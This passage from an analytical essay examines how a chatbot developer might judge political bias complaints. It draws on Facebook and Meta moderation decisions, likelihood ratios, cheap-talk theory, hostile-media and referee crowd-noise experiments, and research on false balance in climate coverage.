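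BuzzFeed presented the decision as an example of placating the right. Facebook responded, in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg personally intervened to soften Alex Jones' Facebook ban* (2021), that Zuckerberg had "called for a more nuanced policy and enforcement strategy". In the same article, a former policy employee said that Zuckerberg did not personally think Jones was a hate figure, which fits Facebook's answer better than BuzzFeed's charge. If the employee was right, Zuckerberg was acting on his own opinion, and neither account identifies a complaint that he was trying to quiet.

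His intervention still did harm. Two former employees said the new rule delayed the removal of militant groups such as the Oath Keepers, who later took part in the attack on the Capitol. But the harm came from an owner overriding the rules his staff had written, which can happen without any outside pressure.

### Dropped fixes and cancelled penalties

The Facebook Papers, a large set of internal documents that the former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress in 2021, are better evidence. Employees wrote them for one another at the time, so they don't depend on anonymous recollection. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe two of them in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*. In a post from August 2019, an employee explained that Facebook had dropped an update meant to favour "high quality" news, as measured by surveys of its users, to avoid charges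 of "perceived anti-conservative bias". In August 2020, another employee wrote that the communications and policy staff had rejected a fix that would have kept some highly partisan pages out of people's feeds, because they expected "certain political entities" to accuse the company of bias.

Facebook had earlier denied withholding News Feed changes because of their effect on one party. It declined to comment when Cameron and colleagues asked about the discrepancy. In both cases the company gave way before anyone had complained about the particular change, so it had no claim to check.

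A data scientist leaving Facebook in December 2020 collected more examples in a memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. Several concern penalties for misinformation. Outside fact-checkers rated posts, and a page that received two strikes in 90 days became a "repeat offender" and could lose reach and advertising, according to NBC News. In early 2020 Kaplan's public policy team asked for reviews of many such penalties, and Facebook lifted them. The data scientist found that the team's interventions in the United States had been almost exclusively on behalf of conservative publishers. One request described a publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain in public about bias.

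PragerU, a conservative media group, received its second strike on Facebook in May 2020 for a video claiming there was no evidence that carbon dioxide is the dominant factor in climate change. A Facebook employee asked for a review, citing "partner sensitivity" and PragerU's advertising spending. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook’s Preferential Treatment Of US Conservatives Puts Its Fact-Checking Program In Danger* reports that Facebook kept the "false" labels but erased the strikes without telling the fact-checkers. If Facebook had thought the ratings were wrong, it would presumably have removed the labels too. But advertising money may also have been a motive, so a large advertiser on the left might have received the same favour.

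A group can raise money by complaining of bias even while the company it accuses is quietly being lenient. PragerU raised $21,637 from a fundraiser that told followers Facebook was censoring conservatives. Its marketing chief said he knew of no help from inside Facebook and that the group's reach had fallen. Facebook said that it alone was responsible for its repeat-offender system.

The memo's fullest example began in 2019, when the anti-abortion group Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Fact-checkers rated the claim false. After Live Action objected and Republican senators complained to Facebook, the company exempted the post from fact-checking under a draft policy that it never released. Live Action also complained to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field, that the checkers had ties to advocacy groups. The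 network upheld the rating but agreed that the checkers should have disclosed those ties, so the complaint was partly justified. Facebook appears to have left the exemption in place after the ruling, which is hard to explain as correcting an error.

Many employees blamed the company's structure, in which the team that wrote the content rules and the team that lobbied governments both reported to Kaplan. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had argued in May 2020 that it is hard to apply principles to politicians while also being responsible for keeping them from regulating the company. The data scientist proposed a firewall like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side. He thought an independent team could supply the knowledge of local politics and law that supposedly made the lobbyists necessary. A colleague replied that his memo missed the larger problem of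 activists on the left and right pushing Facebook to remove too much. Kaplan has said that he "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers, irrespective of ideological viewpoint".

Conservatives read the leaks differently. Power Line, a conservative blog, points to the Journal's finding that employees argued at length about restraining right-wing publishers, while the documents the Journal saw mentioned no similar debate about left-wing ones. On this reading, the staff were also a pressure group, and senior executives were restraining them. If the staff had enforced the rules more strictly against the right, a fair appeals process would have reversed more decisions in the right's favour, so a one-sided list of reversals would prove little.

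This is a serious objection to counting reversals, but it doesn't explain the reasons employees wrote down. One of them, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Facebook employees pushed for greater censorship of conservative publishers, documents show*, said, "We're scared of political backlash if we enforce our policies without exemptions." Someone correcting a colleague's bias would have explained what was wrong with the penalty.

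### YouTube in 2023 and Meta in 2025

No comparable leak covers YouTube's policy change. From December 2020 until June 2, 2023, YouTube removed tens of thousands of videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud in past presidential elections. YouTube said in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* that it stopped because removal, while curbing some misinformation, might also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It kept its rules against misleading people about how, when or whether they could vote.

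YouTube still called the fraud claims false, but it had changed its estimate of whether removing them did any good, and it published no figures to support the new estimate. House Republicans were investigating the company at the time, and the main beneficiaries were people who insisted that Trump had won in 2020. These facts are reason for suspicion, but they don't show who inside YouTube made the decision or what information they had.

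Meta's decision has more of the signs. On January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checkers with notes written and rated by users. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. *Meta says it will end fact checking as Silicon Valley prepares for Trump* (Huo, Bond and Allyn, 2025) describes the surrounding events. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison. Meta had given $1 million to the inauguration fund and, the day before the announcement, had put a long-standing Trump supporter on its board. It also faced a federal antitrust trial in April. The previous week, it had promoted Kaplan to head of global policy, and he explained the change on *Fox & Friends*.

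A reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, and Trump said, "Probably." Trump had no special knowledge of Meta's reasoning and had a strong motive to take credit, so his answer is not a confession, though people often quote it as one.

Meta published no audit or error rate to support the charge of bias, which is more telling. Bill Adair, who co-founded the fact-checking network, said that the company had valued the checkers' independence "up until this morning". Meta's remedy also didn't fit the complaint very well. PolitiFact, one of its first partners, explains that the fact-checkers rated claims, but Meta reduced the reach of the posts. If the problem was censorship, Meta could have kept the ratings and stopped limiting the posts' reach. Zuckerberg also said he would move the content moderation team from California to Texas, where there was "less concern about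 the bias of our teams". The move would address a reputation for bias whether or not the teams were biased.

There is also evidence on the other side. Zuckerberg had been saying since 2016 that Facebook should not be an arbiter of truth, so the new policy was closer to his stated views than the old one. He called the 2024 election a "cultural tipping point", and a company may follow public opinion without giving in to an official. He also said that Meta's systems had made too many mistakes, a claim that could be checked against the company's records.

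### Pressure from Democrats and advertisers

The same questions apply to pressure from the other political side. In 2021, officials in the Biden administration urged social media platforms to take down posts about COVID-19. Critics call this jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a private company over what it carries.

The evidence about YouTube conflicts. In September 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that Biden officials had "continued to press" the company to remove posts that didn't break its rules. In the letter, quoted in Slashdot's *YouTube Reinstating Creators Banned For COVID-19, Election Content*, the lawyers also maintained that the company had continued to set its policies independently. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, called the letter a "coerced confession" and said that 20 Alphabet employees had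 testified under penalty of law and none had described coercion. YouTube had extended its COVID policy to vaccine claims in October 2020, while Trump was president. Within days of sending the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The lawyers were answering subpoenas from a Republican committee, and Raskin chose which testimony to quote, much of it "not that I can recall". But the two accounts overlap more than either party suggests, because officials can press a company hard without its staff feeling coerced. Together they are better evidence that the administration applied pressure than that YouTube gave in. According to AP, the letter also announced that YouTube would reinstate creators it had banned under COVID and election rules it no longer used. If the 2021 removals are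 suspect because officials wanted them, it is also fair to ask whether YouTube made this decision because officials wanted it.

The evidence of yielding to Democrats is stronger at Facebook. In emails from July 2021 that House Republicans later released, its policy chief, Nick Clegg, asked why the company had been removing claims that the virus was man-made. A vice-president answered that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and shouldn't have removed the claims. Zuckerberg wrote to the committee in August 2024 that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months. He said the decisions had been Facebook's own, but that it had changed its enforcement after this pressure and would not make some of the same choices again. The vice-president's answer is as damaging as the posts about fear of conservative backlash, because the vice-president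 attributed the removals to pressure and cited no evidence about the virus.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over the administration's conduct. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their challenge, *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, plaintiffs must show that the defendant caused them an injury, or is about to, and that a court order would help. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the platforms had begun restricting such posts before many of the contacts with officials and had often used their own judgement. The plaintiffs therefore could not trace particular removals to the government or show that it was likely to cause more.

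The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms or violated the First Amendment. The ruling therefore doesn't prove that nothing improper happened, as some Democrats claim, or that censorship occurred, as some Republicans claim. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought one plaintiff had shown enough to sue and that the pressure on Facebook was unconstitutional.

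Advertisers can't prosecute a company, but they too can put pressure on it, by taking their money elsewhere. In January 2020 Zuckerberg defended a new commitment to free speech that he expected to anger many people. That July more than a thousand companies paused their spending on Facebook in a boycott called Stop Hate for Profit, which civil-rights groups had organised to make it act against hate speech. By October Facebook had banned groups and pages devoted to QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory, and Abril (2020) described Zuckerberg as "backpedaling". A rule written to win back advertisers' money would be capitulation by the same definition, but the order of events doesn't show that Facebook wrote this one for that reason. An election was weeks away, and the company had other grounds for worrying about QAnon.

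### Changes that may have corrected real errors

Conservatives can reply that several of these changes were improvements, whatever prompted them. A list of major outlets is a questionable test of what counts as news. Fact-checkers with ties to an advocacy group should disclose them. A platform can reasonably decide to stop deleting arguments about an election that is more than two years old. Liberals could defend the QAnon ban in the same way. A company that refused every change its critics wanted would still be letting them determine its behaviour, and it would have left Gemini generating images of Black and Asian Nazis.

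This reply succeeds for Trending Topics, where Facebook investigated and found a rule worth dropping. It is much less convincing for the erased strikes and the cancelled ranking updates, because the employees who recorded those decisions gave fear of criticism as the reason. The reply fails for the same reason when applied to the removal of posts about the origin of the virus, though there the criticism came from the other political side.

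The record isn't enough to settle the remaining cases. Any judgment of the News Feed redesign depends on slides that Facebook has refused to discuss, and on whether its engineers had found anything wrong with the first version. YouTube would have to release whatever analysis persuaded it that removing election videos did little to prevent violence. To judge Meta's decision, outsiders would need a sample of its fact-checkers' ratings, with errors counted separately for posts from the left and the right. Facebook's internal discussion of the QAnon rules might show whether the boycott influenced them.

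## The view that the claim should be judged apart from the claimant

Some people would judge only the claim, because a developer can rarely find out why someone complained but can usually rerun the prompts. Musk had a commercial reason to mock Gemini's pictures, but the pictures were still wrong. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy.

The argument works best when a complaint contains its own evidence. If the senator publishes her two requests, anyone can put them to the chatbot, and her plans for the election make no difference to the answers. The argument works less well if she says that her office keeps getting weak speeches against rent control but gives no examples. The developer then has to consider how likely she would be to say this if it were false, which depends partly on what she wants. Most bias complaints combine a few checkable examples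 with a general charge that can't be checked.

### How much a complaint is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For a bias complaint, this is the chance of hearing the complaint if the model is slanted, divided by the chance of hearing it if the model is fair. The developer multiplies its earlier odds that the model is slanted by this ratio to get its new odds.

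Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that its model is slanted against opponents of rent control, or odds of 1 to 3. A landlords' association that complains selectively would speak up 60% of the time if the model were slanted and 10% of the time if it were fair. Its complaint is six times as likely if the model is slanted, so it raises the odds to 6 to 3, a probability of 67%. A campaign group that complains about every chatbot every month would do so 98% of the time if the model were slanted and 95% of the time if it were fair. Its complaint is only 1.03 times as likely if the model is slanted, so it raises the probability from 25% to 26%.

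The campaign group may still be right. Its complaint barely changes the probability of a real slant, which stays at about one in four, so the complaint is not evidence that the model is fair. The group's silence would be more informative. If a month passed without a complaint, the ratio would be 2% divided by 5%, or 0.4, and the probability of a slant would fall to 12%.

The ratio is highest for people who complain against their own interest, like the Democrats in Hall's study who saw a slant towards their own party. A large number of complainants is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten thousand people may all be reacting to the same two screenshots. Eveland and Shah (2003), in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias*, surveyed Americans about the press and found that how much people talked about politics overall was unrelated to whether they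 saw bias. People who talked more with those who shared their views saw more bias, and the link was stronger among Republicans. A developer that counts complaints from like-minded people separately may be counting one opinion many times.

### Cheap talk and costly complaints

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey when the two parties want different things. In their model, a sender knows a fact, and a receiver who doesn't know it must choose an action that affects them both. At best, the sender can credibly indicate only a range within which the truth lies, and this range narrows as their interests become closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof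 that the model has equilibria of this kind, but the theorem still holds.

The standard example from this theory can be applied to the senator. Suppose the true slant is equally likely to be any value from 0 (none) to 1 (severe). The developer wants to make a correction exactly as large as the slant, while the senator wants one that is larger by 0.1. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual correction and the one they want. If the developer believed exact figures, the senator would add 0.1 to each. The developer would learn to subtract 0.1, the senator would add more, and her figures would no longer convey any information about the slant.

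This leaves only two messages that the developer can believe, "slight" for a slant below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. The developer corrects by the average slant for the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. At a slant of exactly 0.3, the senator wants a correction of 0.4, halfway between the two, so she gains nothing by misreporting a slant on either side of 0.3. If she wanted only 0.02 more than the true slant, her reports could credibly distinguish five grades of severity. If she wanted 0.25 more, the developer could learn nothing from her.

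Complaints about chatbots differ from this model because the developer can check some of what the senator says. *Strategic Information Transmission* assumes that the sender can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with another family of models, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, so a sensible listener assumes that whatever a speaker withholds would weaken her case. A campaigner who posts genuine screenshots is in much the same position. If the senator won't say how many times she tried, the developer should assume that she tried many times.

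A complaint is more believable when the claimant would lose more by making it falsely than by making it truthfully. Expense alone isn't enough, because her staff would spend the same days hunting for examples whether the model was slanted or fair. A lawsuit is also weak evidence if the plaintiff expects a settlement either way. Complaining can even raise money, as PragerU's fundraiser showed. But if she announced her prompts before running them and promised to publish every answer, she would risk embarrassment if the answers showed no slant. She would take that risk more readily if she had good reason to think the slant was real.

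### Real screenshots, chosen examples

Suppose that, purely by chance, a fair model gives an answer tilted against conservatives 5% of the time and one tilted against liberals 5% of the time. A conservative campaigner who tries 200 prompts will find about ten answers to publish, and her chance of finding none is less than 1 in 25,000. A liberal campaigner who does the same will also find about ten, so both can publish a damning collection of genuine screenshots.

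A slanted model might tilt against conservatives 20% of the time, which would give the first campaigner about forty examples. If she publishes only her best ten, readers see the same thing whether the model is fair or slanted, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. One prompt picked at random would be better evidence, because a tilted answer to it would be four times as likely from the slanted model as from the fair one. She could also make her ten examples useful by reporting how many prompts she tried and how many got tilted answers, since ten out of 200 is a very different result from forty out of 200.

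The claimant's motive is relevant to how she chose her examples, but not to whether the model is slanted. Someone who wants evidence for a campaign has a reason to keep searching for slanted answers and to leave out the balanced ones. But the same selection can happen without a campaign. If 200 people each ask one question and only the ten who get a slanted answer post about it, the public sees the same ten screenshots a campaigner could have collected, even though nobody went looking for them. A company that defends itself by publishing a few balanced answers is also choosing its examples.

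Some faults show up no matter how people choose the examples. If the developer repeats a prompt twenty times and gets the same tilt every time, it can rule out a chance result. It would still need to test new prompts on the same subject, because a few of 200 different questions may have odd wording that reliably produces a strange answer.

### The hostile media experiment

Sincere complaints have their own weakness, the hostile media effect seen in the UPS strike. The classic demonstration used news coverage of a massacre in Beirut in September 1982, when Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the killings. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli,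 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the coverage | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they thought favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they thought unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
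| Neutral viewers they expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The two groups disagreed about what the programmes contained as well as whether they were fair. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each student thought the programmes contained, a large gap in perceived bias remained. They concluded that partisans feel wronged for two separate reasons. Partisans notice or remember more of what hurts their side, and they expect a fair report to agree with them, so an even-handed one seems unfair.

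In both camps, students who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their side. A developer therefore can't assume that an expert's complaint is free of this effect. It also can't treat complaints from both sides as a sign of fairness, as editors often do, because both sides may complain whether the coverage is fair or favours one of them.

The experiment can't show that the coverage was fair, because nobody measured its fairness independently. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group on every question, but Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that this group had a point, since American opinion generally favoured Israel and the better-informed neutral students gave ratings midway between the two groups. They also grant that the media are sometimes "guilty as charged".

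The effect depends on how much people care. In a telephone survey just before the 1980 presidential election, two-thirds of 160 voters told the same researchers that the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. But after the election, when few participants still felt strongly, the researchers repeatedly failed to produce the effect with articles about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Eveland and Shah report that Richard Perloff essentially replicated the Beirut result in 1989 with very similar material. *Citizen perceptions of ideological bias in public service institutions* (van Elsas, Sipma and Meijers, 2025) reports a similar pattern in surveys about judges, police officers, scientists and other public servants in five European countries. Left-wing and right-wing respondents both tended to think these groups leaned towards the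 other side.

People can still recognise a real slant. *When bias accusations hit and when they miss* (Gravesteijn, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,600 people read an article by the Dutch public broadcaster NOS about the country's nitrogen crisis, a dispute over pollution from farming. One version favoured farmers, one favoured environmental interests and one was balanced. Some readers also saw an accusation of bias. Readers of the slanted versions generally identified the direction of the slant, and the accusation made little difference to them. But it made readers of the balanced version more likely to see bias, particularly if they identified strongly with one side. Readers' judgements are therefore some evidence of slant, but a developer should preferably collect them before a campaign of bias accusations begins.

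### Politicians' complaints and perceived bias

A similar process may have occurred across the United States. In January 1988, 12% of Americans surveyed said the news media had a liberal bias in covering the presidential election. By November 1996, 43% did. *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (Watts, Domke and colleagues, 1999) compared this rise with press coverage of the 1988, 1992 and 1996 campaigns. The rise tracked the growing number of news stories about liberal bias, which were driven by allegations from conservative politicians and commentators. Changes in how favourably the press covered the candidates did not explain it. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cites a finding that 92% of the claims of media bias in those three campaigns came from Republicans alleging a liberal slant.

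In *The politics of conservative elites and the "liberal media" argument*, the same team (Domke and colleagues, 1999) found more allegations when journalists were covering Republican candidates relatively favourably. Taken at face value, this gives the complaints a likelihood ratio below 1, so hearing one would be a reason to think the coverage was friendlier than usual. A more innocent explanation is that a candidate who gets plenty of airtime also gets more chances to have complaints reported.

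The evidence from the 1990s is correlational, and van Erkel and Soontjens (2022) note in *Attacking the Gatekeepers* that the public may instead have noticed a real slant. Another analysis found that Bill Clinton received more favourable coverage than George Bush in 1992. Eveland and Shah reply that winning candidates tend to get somewhat better coverage whatever their party. They also cite a review of earlier studies that found no significant partisan bias in newspapers, a small liberal one in television news and a small conservative one in news magazines. Shah co-authored the original work, so he is partly defending his own findings.

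Experiments avoid the problem because the researchers control what people read. In *Politicians and the News Media* (2010), participants read news articles about elected officials, and some also read an attack on the source. As van Erkel and Soontjens describe it, people who saw John McCain accuse the Los Angeles Times of liberal bias rated the paper as more liberal, and those who saw Barack Obama accuse it of conservative bias rated it as more conservative. The content of the article made no difference, but the attacks changed ratings only among people who already leaned toward the politician's side.

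Van Erkel and Soontjens ran their own version in Belgium, a country with fairly nonpartisan news, using 344 people and invented tweets. People who saw their favourite party accuse the public broadcaster of bias rated the broadcaster as less fair to that party, by almost half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Accusations from a party they disliked had no detectable effect, and neither did tweets that called the broadcaster inaccurate. People also trusted the broadcaster as much as before. With only about 70 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed small effects.

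One tweet is a weak test of the effect of decades of complaints, but *Undermining the Fourth Estate* (2025) covers a much longer period, using 10.7 million speeches from the floor of Congress. When politicians of either party criticised the media more, their own supporters' opinion of journalists later fell, even after adjusting for trends in newspapers' editorial bias. Rice University's *Caught in the crossfire* reports an experiment with 3,653 people in which attacks by Republican politicians reduced trust in local news, especially among Republicans. Political attacks could shift public ratings of a chatbot's slant, like those Hall's team collected, in the same way.

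Researchers can also test the complaint itself. The Batten School's *Not fake news* describes a study that found American political journalists to be far more liberal than the public, judging by whom they followed on Twitter. Yet it found no liberal or conservative bias in what they chose to cover. Conservatives were right about the journalists' politics but wrong about their choice of subjects, though a reporter who chooses subjects fairly could still slant the stories.

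### Referees and crowd noise

People who speak of "working the refs" assume that referees give way to pressure, and experiments suggest that referees can do so without meaning to. For *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) showed 40 qualified English referees a video of 47 tackles and other challenges from a match between Liverpool, the home side, and Leicester City. They randomly assigned 22 referees to watch with crowd noise and 18 to watch in silence. The video stopped after each challenge, before the referees could see the original decision, and they had six seconds to record their own.

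Referees who heard the crowd called an average of 12.5 fouls against Liverpool, 15.5% fewer than the 14.8 called by the silent group. They called slightly more fouls against Leicester, 9.9 compared with 9.3, but that difference could easily be chance. They were also unsure of twice as many challenges, 7.4 compared with 3.7. The noise mostly discouraged referees from penalising the home side. Facebook favoured conservative publishers in a similar way when it erased strikes and dropped ranking changes.

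Some of the referees were newly qualified and one had 43 years of experience, but Nevill and colleagues found no sign that the noise affected veterans less. They suggest that a referee with little time to decide may treat the shouting as information about the tackle. He may also avoid the stress of an unpopular call by making no call.

The result for home fouls was only just statistically significant, and every challenge came from one match. Later work supports it, however. Balmer, Nevill and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of crowd noise on soccer refereeing consistency in soccer*, tested whether anxiety explained the effect and again found that noise shifted decisions in favour of the home side. Unkelbach and Memmert (2010), in *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions*, combined an experiment with records of real matches. They argue that referees have a good reason to listen, because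 crowds do react to fouls, but that the noise misleads them when most of the crowd supports one team.

Complaints about an AI model may work in the same way. A sudden rise in complaints is a useful warning if they come from users of all kinds, but less useful if they come mostly from one party's supporters. The comparison has limits, since a developer has days rather than seconds to decide and can run tests that a referee cannot. But the staff who score a disputed answer are also making judgement calls, and they may be more lenient towards the louder side even if they mean to be fair. Nevill and colleagues wonder whether officials who review video should sit in a soundproof booth. A developer could do something similar by not telling its reviewers who complained.

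### What complainants learn

If a developer responds to the number of complaints, the landlords' association has an incentive to copy the campaign group. Complaining every month takes almost no effort and will win it more corrections. As the association becomes less selective, its ratio falls from 6 towards 1, and the developer loses one of its best sources of information.

A developer could reward accuracy instead by publishing the result of every check, including the ones that found nothing. A group that was usually right would gain a reputation worth protecting, and a false complaint would damage the reputation of the group that made it.

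But a developer that stops listening to frequent complainers will miss real faults. Suppose one group sends 100 complaints, of which eight are right, and another sends five, of which four are right. The second group is far more reliable, but the first has found twice as many faults. People whom a model often treats badly would probably also complain often. A developer can't tell from the number of complaints whether a group has a lot to complain about or would complain whatever the model did, but a record of which complaints were right would help.

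A group's track record is better used to decide which complaints to check first than to decide who is right. Rerunning a prompt takes little effort, so a complaint that includes its prompts is worth checking even if the group behind it is right only 8% of the time. A vague charge from the same group can wait. Reviewers' time is limited, though, and a well-organised side could fill the queue with specific complaints, some of them correct. The developer must therefore also look for faults that nobody has reported, or it will correct only the ones that hurt that side.

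## When fairness means balance and when it means accuracy

A developer can rerun a prompt to see how its model answers, but someone still has to judge whether the answer is fair. One person may complain that a chatbot gave only one side, and another that it gave two sides to a question with one right answer. Journalists have argued over both complaints for decades and have terms for the ideas behind them. Impartiality means not favouring a side. Balance means giving opposing sides similar space, depth and tone. Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its evidence or expert support. False balance means giving two claims similar space when the evidence strongly favours one.

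### Balance as a defence against critics

British and American newsrooms made balance routine in the first half of the twentieth century. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) traces this partly to the prestige of scientific objectivity and partly to the hope that citizens would reason their way to their own views. Journalists also wanted to look like neutral professionals.

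The routine also protects reporters. In a 1972 article, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman called objectivity a "strategic ritual" that shields journalists from risks such as libel suits and reprimands from their bosses. A reporter who has to defend the content of a story can appeal only to his own news judgement. Tuchman observed that he is safer if he can point to a procedure, such as quoting other people instead of giving his own opinion.

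If a chatbot answers every political question by listing what supporters and opponents say, its developer can defend itself against complaints of bias by pointing to that format, even if nobody has checked whether either side is right.

Terzian describes a case from the 2019 British election in which the BBC put balance ahead of accuracy. The Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's main television bulletin reported the claim alongside a rebuttal from the Labour leader, without saying whether it was true. The BBC's own fact-checkers had concluded that the 40 hospitals were not being built, but only readers of its website learned that.

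### Climate change in American newspapers

The best-known evidence that balance can mislead comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). The study analysed a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories about global warming it found in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, from 1988 to 2002. During those years the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded with growing confidence that human activity was contributing to the warming.

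Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause of global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest were split almost evenly between stories that gave only the human explanation and stories that stressed doubts about it.

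Coverage had started out closer to the science, with most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasising the human contribution. The balanced format took over from 1990, as the subject became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources.

A reporter who always prints a second view gives people whose position is poorly supported by the evidence a reason to supply one. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan, leaked in 1998, by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. The planners proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on influencing the media. They would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. They didn't need to accuse any newspaper of bias, because reporters who always printed a second view would publish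 these doubts anyway.

Boykoff and Boykoff also counted balance as bias in 367 stories about what to do about climate change. Of these, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or compulsory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff called this a distortion because they believed scientists generally agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain (2008), a blog, accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the study conflates scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is right. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions will cause, but the choice between a tax and voluntary cuts also depends on who should pay and how much people owe to later generations. Of the study's two figures, only the 53% is good evidence of false balance.

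Press coverage of climate change has changed since the 2004 study, which people still cite as evidence about today's press. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (6%) gave false balance and 113 (4%) denied or minimised the human role. Several historically conservative papers, including Britain's Daily Mail and Canada's National Post, were significantly less accurate than the rest.

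The two studies covered different newspapers, and the later one included editorials and letters, so the fall from 53% to 6% is only approximate. Still, a critic who relies on the 2004 figure is making an outdated complaint. A complaint about a chatbot can become outdated within months, because developers replace their models often.

### What readers conclude from two opposing experts

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers discount a dissenting expert once they know how few others agree with him. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement on which a panel of leading economists had voted, along with the result of the vote. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

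| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

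Presenting both sides misled readers mainly where the economists largely agreed. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the vote, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided, the comments changed perceptions of agreement very little.

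The effect was small, but Koehler gave readers an exact count, which few news stories include. He found a similar effect with film reviews, and it was larger when participants had to rate each quoted review, which forced them to read it.

Terzian imagines someone who inherits an unsigned painting and consults two art historians, who disagree about whether a famous artist made it. With nothing else to go on, the owner reasonably treats the question as open. A reader who sees one expert on each side of a scientific question can reasonably do the same, unless the reporter says how unusual one expert's view is.

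Telling readers where the weight of evidence lies seems to help. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside them and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The drop disappeared when people then read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, telling readers about the consensus gave the best protection against falsely balanced articles, and explaining beforehand how such articles mislead also worked.

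Adding speakers to the stronger side may not reduce the harm done by false balance. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people in three experiments mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease. They found no evidence that five advocates facing one denier limited the damage better than three facing three. A warning about false balance before the debate did limit the damage.

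None of these experiments used a chatbot, and it is unclear why a sentence worked for Imundo when exact figures did not fully work for Koehler. But the experiments suggest that a model should state the weight of evidence in words, since giving the stronger side five paragraphs and the weaker side one may not be enough.

### Due impartiality at the BBC

British broadcasting rules already allow for unequal evidence. They require "due impartiality", and *Broadcast Code Section 5*, from the media regulator Ofcom, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject. A programme does not have to divide its time equally or represent every argument. The BBC's guidelines also require due weight. An older edition, BBC's *Section 4 Impartiality*, says that minority views need not receive the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but that leaving out an important perspective may make the BBC look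 partial.

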